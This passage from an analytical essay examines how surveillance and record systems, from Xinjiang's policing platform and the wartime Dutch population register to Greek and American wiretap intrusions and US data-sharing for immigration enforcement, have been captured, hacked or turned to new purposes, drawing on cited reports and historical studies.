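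The platform receives data from checkpoints, cameras (some with facial recognition), visitor systems at schools and housing compounds, and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also appears to draw on records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials add details they gather in people's homes, such as residents' height, blood type and car colour. The platform links all this to each person's national identity number.

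The app lists 36 types of people who need special attention. They include people who have returned from abroad, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who have stopped using a smartphone, and people who rarely use their front door or talk to their neighbours. Officials must also record whether someone uses any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic. Only a few of the categories, such as knowing how to make explosives, have an obvious link to violence. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

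Many of these rules require little or no AI. If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch thinks the system may be less sophisticated than the authorities claim. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, described it to ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. The app's code supports Human Rights Watch's view, but the central system could contain more advanced software that the researchers did not see. In either case, simple rules applied to linked records were enough to give officials long lists of people to detain.

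According to a leaked document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious to officials in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. The outcome for the remaining 400 or so is unclear.

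The bulletin also explains how officials were to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and milder controls. The platform attached weighted tags to people, and officials were to decide according to those weights. Extra tags brought harsher treatment. These measures did not reach some people because they had moved away, or because they had died and somebody else was using their papers. The bulletin describes public officials and university students as difficult to handle.

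ICIJ published the document with three other bulletins and a manual for running the camps, and had experts check them. One of the experts, Mulvenon, found that they exactly matched the templates for classified Chinese documents. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, denied that there were any detention camps, and said that there had been no terrorist incidents for three years, partly because of its vocational centres. It tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang, so outsiders cannot easily check that claim. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the platform identified terrorists precisely, because a government that detained a large enough share of the population would catch most plotters however it chose whom to detain.

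Other bulletins show how quickly the Command could search the same data for a different group, even one that did not resemble past terrorists. The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), dated 16 June, reported 1,535 names from a search for people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Five days later, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

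A second leak includes the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, dated around late 2018. One woman, whom it calls Ms. T, was on the list because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions. They did not accuse any of these detainees of committing, supporting or plotting violence, and about four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done.

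Even the imaginary detector, which is far better than anything known to exist in Xinjiang, would put only about two plotters on a list of 2,000, so the absence of alleged plotters from the actual list is less surprising than it sounds. The actual list does show that the authorities were willing to detain people without waiting for evidence of a plot.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that the targets had widened. At first, he or she said, officials arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a banned group or taken part in riots. After quotas were introduced, they began to arrest drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later the staff grew tired or uneasy, and many faked their checks. If the platform had lost track of a villager, an official might ask him whether he had been working in his fields, and record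 that all was well as soon as he said yes.

This reluctance gave some people a little protection, and it existed only because the platform relied on so many people. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people in their homes. Software that could question a villager by phone, compare his answers with his location history and file the report would not become tired or uneasy. There is no evidence that the platform works this way, but language models are well suited to the paperwork those officials faked.

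The authorities use the data not only for detention but also to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. Each new use takes little extra work because the files already exist and officials only have to search them for different information.

The Chinese government commissioned the Xinjiang platform for control, has operated it throughout, and built in no safeguards against that use, so this is not a case of capture. The stated aim of predicting terrorism doesn't change that, because the same government set the criteria, the quotas and the punishments. Like other systems designed for repression, the platform shows what monitoring and prediction can do, but not how often protective systems are captured.

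### Monitoring things instead of people

Monitoring things, such as dangerous materials, rather than people can still expose people to repression, as Xinjiang also shows. Once officials have tied each electricity meter to a household and each household to identity numbers, they can use the meter to flag a family for using an "abnormal" amount of electricity. How much a sensor endangers individuals depends on whether its readings can be traced to a particular person and whether it can detect anything other than the original hazard.

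Radiation detectors do well by both standards. A detector at a port responds to gamma rays or neutrons, and no software change can make it detect union membership. But patients recently treated with radioactive medicine can set it off, which reveals something about their health, and a dishonest officer could use a supposed alarm as a pretext for searching a car. The larger danger comes from equipment installed beside the detector. If a camera photographs every passing number plate, the government has a network for tracking cars, regardless of what the detectors find. A camera that takes a picture only after an alarm would still give investigators much of what they need, while giving far less information to anyone who captured the system.

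Wastewater sampling is easier to retarget, because a laboratory that tests sewage for a virus can test the next sample for illegal drugs. People are protected mainly by dilution, since a positive sample from a treatment plant that serves 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A positive sample from the drain of a dormitory with 300 residents could justify testing them all, and sampling the drain of a single house amounts to a medical test of the family without their consent. Moving the sampler upstream would therefore turn a public health programme into surveillance of individuals, even if the test, laboratory and staff stayed the same. A rule that set a minimum number of people for each sampling point would address this, and anyone could check compliance by looking at where the samplers are.

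Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request against a list of dangerous sequences. Each request comes from an identifiable customer, so this screening lacks the anonymity of sewage monitoring. A government that controlled the list could add sequences used in research it disliked, and one that obtained the order records could learn what foreign scientists and companies were working on. Either abuse would seriously harm the researchers affected. But few people order DNA, and most of them work in laboratories, so the records would contain nothing about the great majority of citizens.

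Some sensors that monitor places fall between the two kinds of monitoring. Ryan and colleagues describe an AI satellite over the region around Hong Kong that, according to the company behind it, gathers environmental data and helps with disaster response. They add that its sensors, which can make out details less than a metre across, can also monitor individual people and vehicles. A satellite image is unlikely to show who owns a car, so the satellite would threaten individuals mainly if an operator could match its images with phone locations or number plates.

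Tracking AI chips is a newer proposal to stop restricted hardware from reaching governments or groups that might misuse it. The Insider explains that manufacturers can record a chip's location when it connects to the internet. If a server sold to a buyer in Malaysia turns up in Shenzhen, the American government can blacklist the company that resold it. In this form, the tracking reveals little about individuals because the chips sit in data centres owned by companies and governments.

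Chip location tracking would reveal more if regulators extended it to smaller chips. A model that checks messages against a written policy can already run on a card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have. A rule that covered every chip able to run a useful model would therefore put a location tracker in private homes. Regulators could also move from asking where a chip is to asking who is using it. American technology companies already check the end users of their hardware to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad. Records of what each customer runs would help catch smugglers, but a government could also use them to identify journalists or activists who were using AI to search leaked files.

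Remote tracking also fails against some of the users it is most important to catch. The Insider reports that authoritarian governments run their chips, including those behind citywide video surveillance, on networks without an internet connection, where remote tracking cannot reach them. Ordinary owners need the internet, so they could still be tracked.

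## Monitoring systems taken over by invaders and intruders

Outsiders can capture a monitoring system by seizing the territory where it runs or by breaking in over a network. Network intruders can reach only what is connected to the network, but they may keep their access for years.

### The Dutch population register

The best-known system to be seized was built for ordinary administration rather than to prevent harm. Dutch municipalities had kept registers of all their residents since 1850, and in 1940 they replaced the bound volumes with a separate card for each person, according to Prins's *Population register data, basis for the Netherlands Population Statistics* (2017). The cards recorded religion, and clerks updated them after events such as a marriage or a change of address. In 1938 the statistician H. W. Methorst wrote that the new system would follow people "from cradle to grave",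 simplify municipal work and help social research, according to Seltzer and Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001). He and J. L. Lentz, who later ran the registration office, had already imagined data complete enough to form a "paper human", a phrase Young quotes in *Administration II*.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. The occupiers defined Jews by ancestry, which the cards did not show, so in January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that hardly anyone is known to have refused. The Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jewish.

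Clerks copied the answers onto the municipal cards and sent the forms to Lentz's office in The Hague. His staff used the forms to make two copies of a separate card catalogue of Jews, and gave one to the German agency that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork. The catalogue took months to make, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they ordered municipalities to hand over lists of their Jewish residents in 1941 and again in 1942. Trains began to leave Westerbork for the death camps in July 1942.

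The register also helped officials check identity cards, which were hard to forge. On 27 March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance, disguised as police officers, entered the Amsterdam registry and used explosives to set fire to the cards, to stop officials from comparing false papers with the originals. They destroyed only part of the collection, usually estimated at about 15 per cent, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. By then the Germans had deported a large share of the city's Jews. The fire also did not affect the catalogue in The Hague, its German copy or the lists that the security police already had.

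No single office held all the municipal cards, which would have been an obstacle to a minister acting alone, but the occupier could send the same order to every town hall. According to Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*, the Dutch government had fled abroad, leaving instructions for senior civil servants to stay and cooperate with the occupiers in the interests of the population. The Germans therefore gained both the data and a working organisation that kept it up to date and collected more when they asked.

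### How much the register explains

A much larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. Griffioen and Zeller give these approximate figures:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74 per cent |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38 per cent |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25 per cent |

Other counts differ slightly, with Seltzer and Anderson giving 73, 40 and 25 per cent. The Dutch total in the table includes suicides and people who died in hiding. If the Dutch share had matched the Belgian one, about 53,000 people would have died instead of 104,000. Historians disagree about how much of that difference was due to the register.

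The historian J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, puts most weight on the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially the nearly complete registration and the identity cards. Belgians and the French were more used to evading their governments, so their registers were worse. Seltzer and Anderson also think registration was important. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they suggest this was because the refugees avoided registering. Croes's findings make this explanation doubtful. Hardly anyone seems to have avoided registering, and outside Amsterdam German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch ones. Jews of other foreign nationalities did survive more often, but that may have had nothing to do with registration.

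Croes and Peter Tammes compared the wartime lists with a memorial book of the dead and calculated how many Jews had survived in each of 306 municipalities. The survival rate was 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 52 per cent in Enschede and only 12 per cent in Winschoten, although every municipality had registered Jews in the same way. Croes concludes that nearly complete registration cannot explain the low national survival rate.

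This goes further than his evidence allows. A factor that was the same everywhere cannot explain why the death rates in Enschede and Winschoten differed, but it could have raised both. To test that, historians would have to compare countries with better and worse registers, and those countries also differed in many other ways. The local figures do refute the idea that registration made death certain, since about half of the people on Enschede's list survived.

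Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to the German police, who had sole control of the deportations in the Netherlands. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later cancelled them, so many people did not try to hide until it was too late. In Belgium, violent raids frightened Jews into hiding sooner, and resistance networks formed earlier to help them. Croes emphasises how fiercely the police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. He estimates that they caught at least 12,000, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had hidden. Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high because it seems to include people arrested for other offences, such as breaking the curfew.

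The register could have played an important role even if these explanations are right. The police could send summonses and exemptions only to people whose names and addresses they knew. But once a family had gone into hiding, its registered address was no longer enough to find it, and the police had to rely on informers and bounty hunters. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews for money. The register probably did most of its harm in the first stage, while people still lived at their registered addresses.

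### The systems left in Afghanistan

By the time the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, foreign donors had spent years paying for biometric databases in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems. Five were the national identity system, a database of soldiers' and police officers' fingerprints and irises, and separate payroll systems for the army and police, the intelligence service, and the Supreme Court. The sixth was an American military database with records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. The American military used it to identify people who might be dangerous, but also enrolled Afghans who worked on US-funded projects.

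Some of these records would be very useful for finding people. The army and police payroll listed officers' relatives and home addresses, and two people who had vouched for each recruit. The Supreme Court's system held judges' fingerprints and the number plates of their cars.

The best evidence that the Taliban used such technology comes from a former military commander they detained for twelve days in November 2021. He said they took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device he recognised from his training, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they let him go. This shows that the Taliban had a working device and wanted to use it, but not that they had the right data. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* points out that the failed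 match could even mean somebody had prevented the misuse.

Other reports are less certain. One judge said Taliban fighters looked for her at her mother's house, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system. Judges in an online group said fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a colleague who was renewing his passport. A Taliban commander told a news site that his unit was using handheld scanners to search national databases for journalists and human rights workers, but he may have been boasting to frighten them. There were also reports from 2016 and 2017, years before the takeover, that insurgents had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that nobody knows where the insurgents' data came from.

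Human Rights Watch also documented 47 cases between August and October 2021 in which the Taliban killed former members of the security forces or made them disappear. It did not establish that biometric records had led to any of them. The Taliban also had lists of names and photographs at checkpoints, and neighbours could inform on people.

Fear of the databases did harm even without proof that they had been used. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* describes tens of thousands of former officials, judges and activists who were still in hiding in 2022 and worried that the records would expose them. Some had foreseen the danger and concealed their work, which may have protected them better than anything the system's designers had done. A former deputy commander had registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five judges had not mentioned their profession.

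The designers had restricted regional offices to the identity records for their own region, and had made newer versions of the American handheld device store less data locally. But soldiers needed to identify people in places with poor connections, so even the newer devices kept several thousand profiles in memory, with details such as which American agency a person worked for. Anyone who picked up a device and could operate it might get those profiles.

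The Taliban may not have gained access to the army and police payroll. A UN employee assumed they had full access because they were now the government, but a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. He believed the Americans had removed the servers. If he is right, the records were safe because someone outside the Taliban's reach could cut off access in time. The Dutch register had no such protection, since its cards and clerks were all in occupied territory.

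### The tapped phones in Athens

Intruders can spy on a country without capturing any of its territory. Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown people tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including those of Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his ministers of defence and foreign affairs. They also tapped the phones of activists, journalists and an employee of the American embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

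The intruders used a wiretapping function that telephone companies install for the police. Normally, an officer brings a court warrant to the company, and an employee enters it in a management program. The telephone exchange then copies the suspect's calls to a police line. An audit can reveal a tap that has no warrant by comparing the program's list of warrants with the exchange's list of active taps.

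Vodafone Greece had not bought the management program, but a routine upgrade in 2003 had installed the part that copies calls. The intruders secretly added their own software to four exchanges and used it to send copies of conversations, along with the callers' locations, to mobile phones they controlled. This gave them live access to calls without the court orders that were supposed to control it.

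The missing program might not have exposed the intruders. They stored the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the exchange's memory and changed the software so that technicians who inspected it would see nothing unusual. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend auditing an exchange from a separate computer, whose records an intruder inside the exchange cannot alter. Intruders could also get around a rule that several people must approve each tap if only the captured exchange enforced it.

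The scheme came to light by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson, the manufacturer of the exchanges, investigated the fault and found the software. Vodafone immediately removed it, which probably warned the intruders before the police could locate their phones. The company also lost access logs during an upgrade and destroyed old visitor books. It had kept the exchanges' transaction logs for only five days because they took up space needed for billing data. The Greek communications regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

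When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible, or whether they had broken in from outside or had help from an employee. The case may therefore be partly a capture by insiders. Spinellis notes on his website that the security researcher Matt Blaze took it as evidence that built-in wiretapping functions become attractive targets.

### Salt Typhoon and American wiretaps

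A much larger intrusion into American telephone networks became public in 2024. Investigators attributed it to Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In November, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. The hackers had also obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about requests law enforcement had made under court orders.

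The agencies did not say that the hackers had used the police systems to start their own taps, so this finding does not establish that China took over America's wiretaps. The Record reported that the hackers had intercepted audio and text in some cases, but that does not show which equipment they used. A senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets and that the campaign had "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).

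SecureWorld (2024) raised the possibility that a foreign government might use even a list of court-ordered requests to find out which of its agents the FBI had discovered. If Dana Orlov's name were on such a list, she would face a different danger, because the thief would learn that the police suspected her but not that they had found only potatoes.

As a safeguard, American law required police to get a court's authority before making a request. The hackers bypassed this requirement by going into the companies' networks directly. Network security should have stopped them, but by April 2025 they were known to have breached at least nine American telecoms firms over two years, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

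Officials said in December 2024, after the breach had been disclosed, that the hackers probably still had access. CISA (2025) and agencies from several countries warned in August 2025 that Chinese state hackers, whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's, were still trying to keep long-term access to networks around the world. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, ruled in January 2025 that the country's wiretapping law also obliged companies to protect this information from intruders. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, supported the ruling, but the commission withdrew it in November 2025.

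### The cameras in Tehran

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all the city's traffic cameras years earlier. The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) repeats the newspaper's account, which came from two people familiar with the matter. They said the intruders encrypted the images and sent them to servers in Israel. One camera reportedly showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked.

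The cameras seem to have been useful mainly because Israel could link their images to other information. Berman writes in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the Israeli military used algorithms to work out the bodyguards' routines, while the CIA had a human source on Khamenei. According to Lawfare, live information from the cameras and phone networks then helped confirm that a meeting at the compound was going ahead. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel spent years hacking nearly every traffic camera in Tehran* adds that Israel interfered with nearby phone towers so that the bodyguards' phones seemed busy and nobody could warn them.

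The strike and Khamenei's death are well established, but the claims about the cameras and phones are not, because all these accounts rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to advertise Israel's abilities. If the sources are right, Israel gained live access to the cameras and also some ability to act within the phone network. Iran had strong reasons to protect both systems, but too little is publicly known about their security to say what failed.

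The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026) notes that the cameras were also part of a state surveillance system that helps the authorities identify protesters and opponents. Through the hack, the rulers who owned this repressive system became its targets. Gurdeep Singh Sappal, an Indian politician, argues in The Wire that fear of being watched in the same way could give rulers a selfish reason to limit surveillance. He admits that they may instead hide their own movements and go on watching everyone else, which would be much easier for them.

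### What a fair sample would need

Critics can object that these five cases are famous because something went wrong. Many countries have kept population registers for decades without using them to persecute anyone, and those registers rarely attract attention. Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases in which governments misused population data or officials tried to develop it in ways that made misuse very likely. Six of the ten concern the Holocaust. They looked for misuse, so their list cannot show how common it is. Ten cases among twenty countries that had kept such data would suggest a much greater danger than ten among two hundred.

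The Dutch population register has existed for more than 175 years, and a hostile power controlled it for only five of them, but those five years were disastrous. The modern version would be easier to seize, because an occupier would no longer need to write to each town hall. Prins explains that the interior ministry now keeps a central database with copies of every municipality's records. These link people to their parents, spouses and children, and the system keeps nearly all old data, including former addresses.

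To estimate how often capture happens, researchers would first need to choose a set of systems without knowing what became of them. *Population registers in different countries* (2019), a study meant to help the Dutch government learn from other systems, covers every EU member state and several other countries. It would be a useful start, but it describes registers in use at the time. A sample of only those registers would leave out systems that disappeared along with the governments that ran them, and would probably make capture look rarer than it is.

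The researchers would also have to record which threats each system had faced. A register in a country that no enemy has invaded provides almost no evidence of what an invader would do with it. For seizures, the most useful figure would be the share of seized registers that the new rulers misused. The researchers would need to count separately the cases in which a lawful government repurposed its own data. They would also need a separate count of break-ins, because a system can face thousands of attempted intrusions in a year when nobody invades.

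Undiscovered break-ins are the hardest to count. Greek ministers learned that someone was tapping their phones only because some text messages failed to arrive, and the reported intrusion in Tehran lasted for years. Some systems that look safe may therefore have intruders in them now. Leaving these systems out would understate how often capture happens, while relying on famous failures overstates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

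Even a reliable count of captured systems would not show how much harm they added, because persecutors can also find victims without good records. The Nazis killed about 80,000 Jews in France, where the registers were worse than in the Netherlands, and the Taliban could find some of their enemies by asking neighbours. To estimate the added harm, researchers would have to compare similar places that had better and worse records when a hostile power arrived. Historians have detailed figures for hundreds of Dutch municipalities but still disagree about how much harm the registers added.

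## Monitoring systems turned to new purposes by their own governments

The people who run a monitoring system can misuse it without breaking into it. An employee can look up someone without a legitimate reason, and a government can use the whole system for a purpose it once ruled out.

### Employees with a login

In 2013, a US senator asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, how often its staff had deliberately misused its powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that it had confirmed twelve cases since the start of 2003. At least eight involved a current or former partner. A woman on the staff found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and targeted the number, and the agency's system recorded his voice. A man on the staff listened to calls from nine numbers belonging to foreign women over about five years.

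Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for a large agency, and it includes only the people the agency caught. Five cases came to light through the employee's own admission or a lie-detector test, one of them seven years after the search. Reviews of search logs uncovered four others, including one within four days. An employee who kept quiet and whose searches looked ordinary might never have been counted. Seven of the twelve resigned or retired before any punishment took effect, and the inspector general reported no criminal trials.

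Many more people have this kind of access in local police departments. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and its customers can search the number plates for up to 30 days. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) describes an officer who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times, each time giving "investigation" as the reason. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that a Kentucky officer, who claimed to be investigating drug crimes, made 2,048 searches for two vehicles belonging to the mother of his child, 241 of them while she had a protection order against him. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026) puts the number of reported cases across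 the country in the dozens.

Police departments reply that the system also catches abusers. After prosecutors charged one of its former officers, the department in Katy, Texas, said that Flock keeps a permanent record of who searched, when and why, and that newer software locks out officers whose searches look abnormal (FOX 26 Houston, *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*). The Kentucky case partly supports this. Flock's new auditing software flagged the officer in August 2026, and he was in custody the next day. But he had made the searches between January and May, so the software helped to punish him but did not protect her at the time.

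In Milwaukee, the victim discovered the searches on a website that publishes police search logs. A Massachusetts woman who had changed her identity to escape an officer found his searches in a similar way, according to Jalopnik's *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend*. Flock has since begun removing officers' identities and search targets from the logs that agencies share. Publishing plate numbers could warn genuine suspects, but removing these details will make it harder for future victims to discover that an officer has searched for them.

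These employees all misused individual searches without changing the system's purpose. Their employers also had good reason to stop them, since an officer who uses the system to stalk someone embarrasses the police chief. But if the chief or the government decides to change the system's purpose, the search logs go to the same people who ordered the change.

### Promises about census and health data

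Before the 1940 census, President Roosevelt assured Americans that nobody would disclose information about any individual. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for individual city blocks. The army used them in 1942 to plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps. The bureau could argue that it had kept the promise because the counts contained no names, but the army could still use them to find the blocks where Japanese Americans lived.

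Congress then suspended the promise through the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the bureau give individual records to other departments for use in the war. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service details of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Those people had no way to learn of the transfer until 2007, when Seltzer and Anderson published evidence they had found of it.

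The census was probably not essential to the removals, because the army posted notices ordering families to report and most did. The tables made planning faster, much as the Dutch register did, but the episode is more useful as evidence of how a promise of confidentiality can be withdrawn. Congress suspended the confidentiality rule openly and lawfully, in a year of wartime fear, and the rule returned only in 1947, after the camps had closed.

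Singapore's government broke a promise about how it would use contact-tracing data, without passing a new law. In March 2020 it released TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby, so that health officials could warn people who had met someone with Covid-19. Ministers said they would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly four in five residents had joined. That month a minister told parliament that the police could already obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, which let them demand almost any evidence. The minister in charge of the programme admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. Police had used the power to obtain TraceTogether data once, in a murder case.

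The app stored each person's contact log on their own phone and deleted entries after 25 days. This would have made it difficult for an intruder to collect everyone's contacts at once, but police could still order a suspect to upload the log. After public anger, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which was less protection than ministers had originally promised. The government shut down the programme once the epidemic had eased.

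### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in records of payments, travel, medical care and other daily activities. After protests from left and right, Congress cut off funding in September 2003, before the programme was in full use.

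But a classified annex to the same law allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that two of the main components had moved, under new names, to a research group based at the NSA. Work on privacy protection, the research most likely to limit abuse, had ended with the public part of the programme. It had included software to hide people's identities until an analyst could justify seeing them.

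### The 2025 order against "information silos"

Total Information Awareness would have needed new software to join records held by different bodies. On 20 March 2025 President Trump instead tried to remove the administrative barriers to joining them. He ordered agency heads to eliminate "information silos" by giving chosen federal officials access to all unclassified agency records and by sharing and combining those records across departments. He also sought unfettered access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applied only as far as existing law allowed, so it did not repeal protections such as tax confidentiality.

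The stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud, a serious aim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An office that cannot see death records, for example, may keep paying benefits to the dead. But linking records also makes individuals easier to find, as it did with Dana Orlov.

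EPIC alleges in *Emergency Relief Sought to Protect Upcoming Elections* (2025) that agencies went beyond the law and secretly merged personal data into central databases. EPIC is one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit described there. Courts have since examined several of the data transfers in more detail.

### Tax and health records for immigration enforcement

After the Watergate scandal revealed that the Nixon administration had abused tax records, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them except under strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations outside tax law. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address in writing, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information.

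In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS usually looked for a matching name and taxpayer number but did not compare the address ICE had supplied with its own. It required only that the address field contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, and some of the addresses read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee, a list that would take one person about 190 years to investigate at a rate of one case per working day.

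The courts have let the agreement stand but ruled against the way the agencies carried it out. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement, because the tax code allows the IRS to release an address in response to a proper request. In September the same court upheld an order against the bulk procedure. The government had argued that an official could be personally engaged in an investigation that began with a broad look at the data, and that the order hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote, "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026).

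By then ICE already had the addresses. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the court said unlawful disclosures would probably be difficult or impossible to remedy. A judge in Massachusetts has forbidden ICE to use the addresses, and the government has appealed. At a hearing on 7 October 2026, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, rejected the September ruling and said it would keep using every lawful means to find and deport people with final removal orders (MundoNow, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE*).

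Health records were also turned to immigration enforcement, but a court limited their use. In June 2025 federal health officials gave DHS data from several states on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A later agreement offered ICE access to records on all 79 million members. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge in California blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. In December, after the agencies had explained their reasons, the same judge allowed ICE to obtain basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information or the records of citizens and permanent residents.

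### Bought data and shared cameras

Agencies can avoid some of these limits by buying data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But apps and advertisers also collect location data, and data brokers gather this data and sell it to governments. Officials have argued that they don't need a warrant for data anyone can buy. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies, including ICE, had used such data without following privacy rules. ICE bought access again in 2025. In August 2026, *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) still described federal purchases of bulk data as entirely legal.

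Towns usually buy Flock's license plate cameras to solve local crimes, but if they share the images with other police departments, the images can also be used for federal immigration enforcement. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal officers or with an apparent immigration purpose. Flock later acknowledged running trials with two federal agencies and paused the trials. Illinois officials found that border agents had searched data from cameras in their state, where the law forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement.

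Thousands of bodies own parts of the Flock camera network, but a member can often search many other members' cameras, so a federal agency may need only one cooperative officer. If 1,000 departments had access and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance of at least one agreeing would be over 99.99 per cent. Dispersed control would protect against misuse if several departments had to approve each search, but when any one of them can approve it, the network becomes easier to misuse as it grows. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which studied Flock, the Xinjiang platform and four other systems, also concludes that fragmented systems can avoid oversight because nobody is clearly accountable.

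In January 2026 a federal judge rejected a claim that the Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Local governments have restrained the company more than that court did. Stow, the Massachusetts town whose officer searched for the woman who had fled him, cancelled its contract and took its cameras down, and Tempe, Arizona, cancelled in August.

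### Voter rolls and AI matching

The most disputed new use of combined records is in elections. The federal SAVE system was designed to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. In 2025 the administration expanded it so states could check their voter rolls. At least 25 states joined, and SAVE has checked 67 million registrations, according to UA.News' *US Supreme Court allows states to use SAVE database*, which relays a France 24 report.

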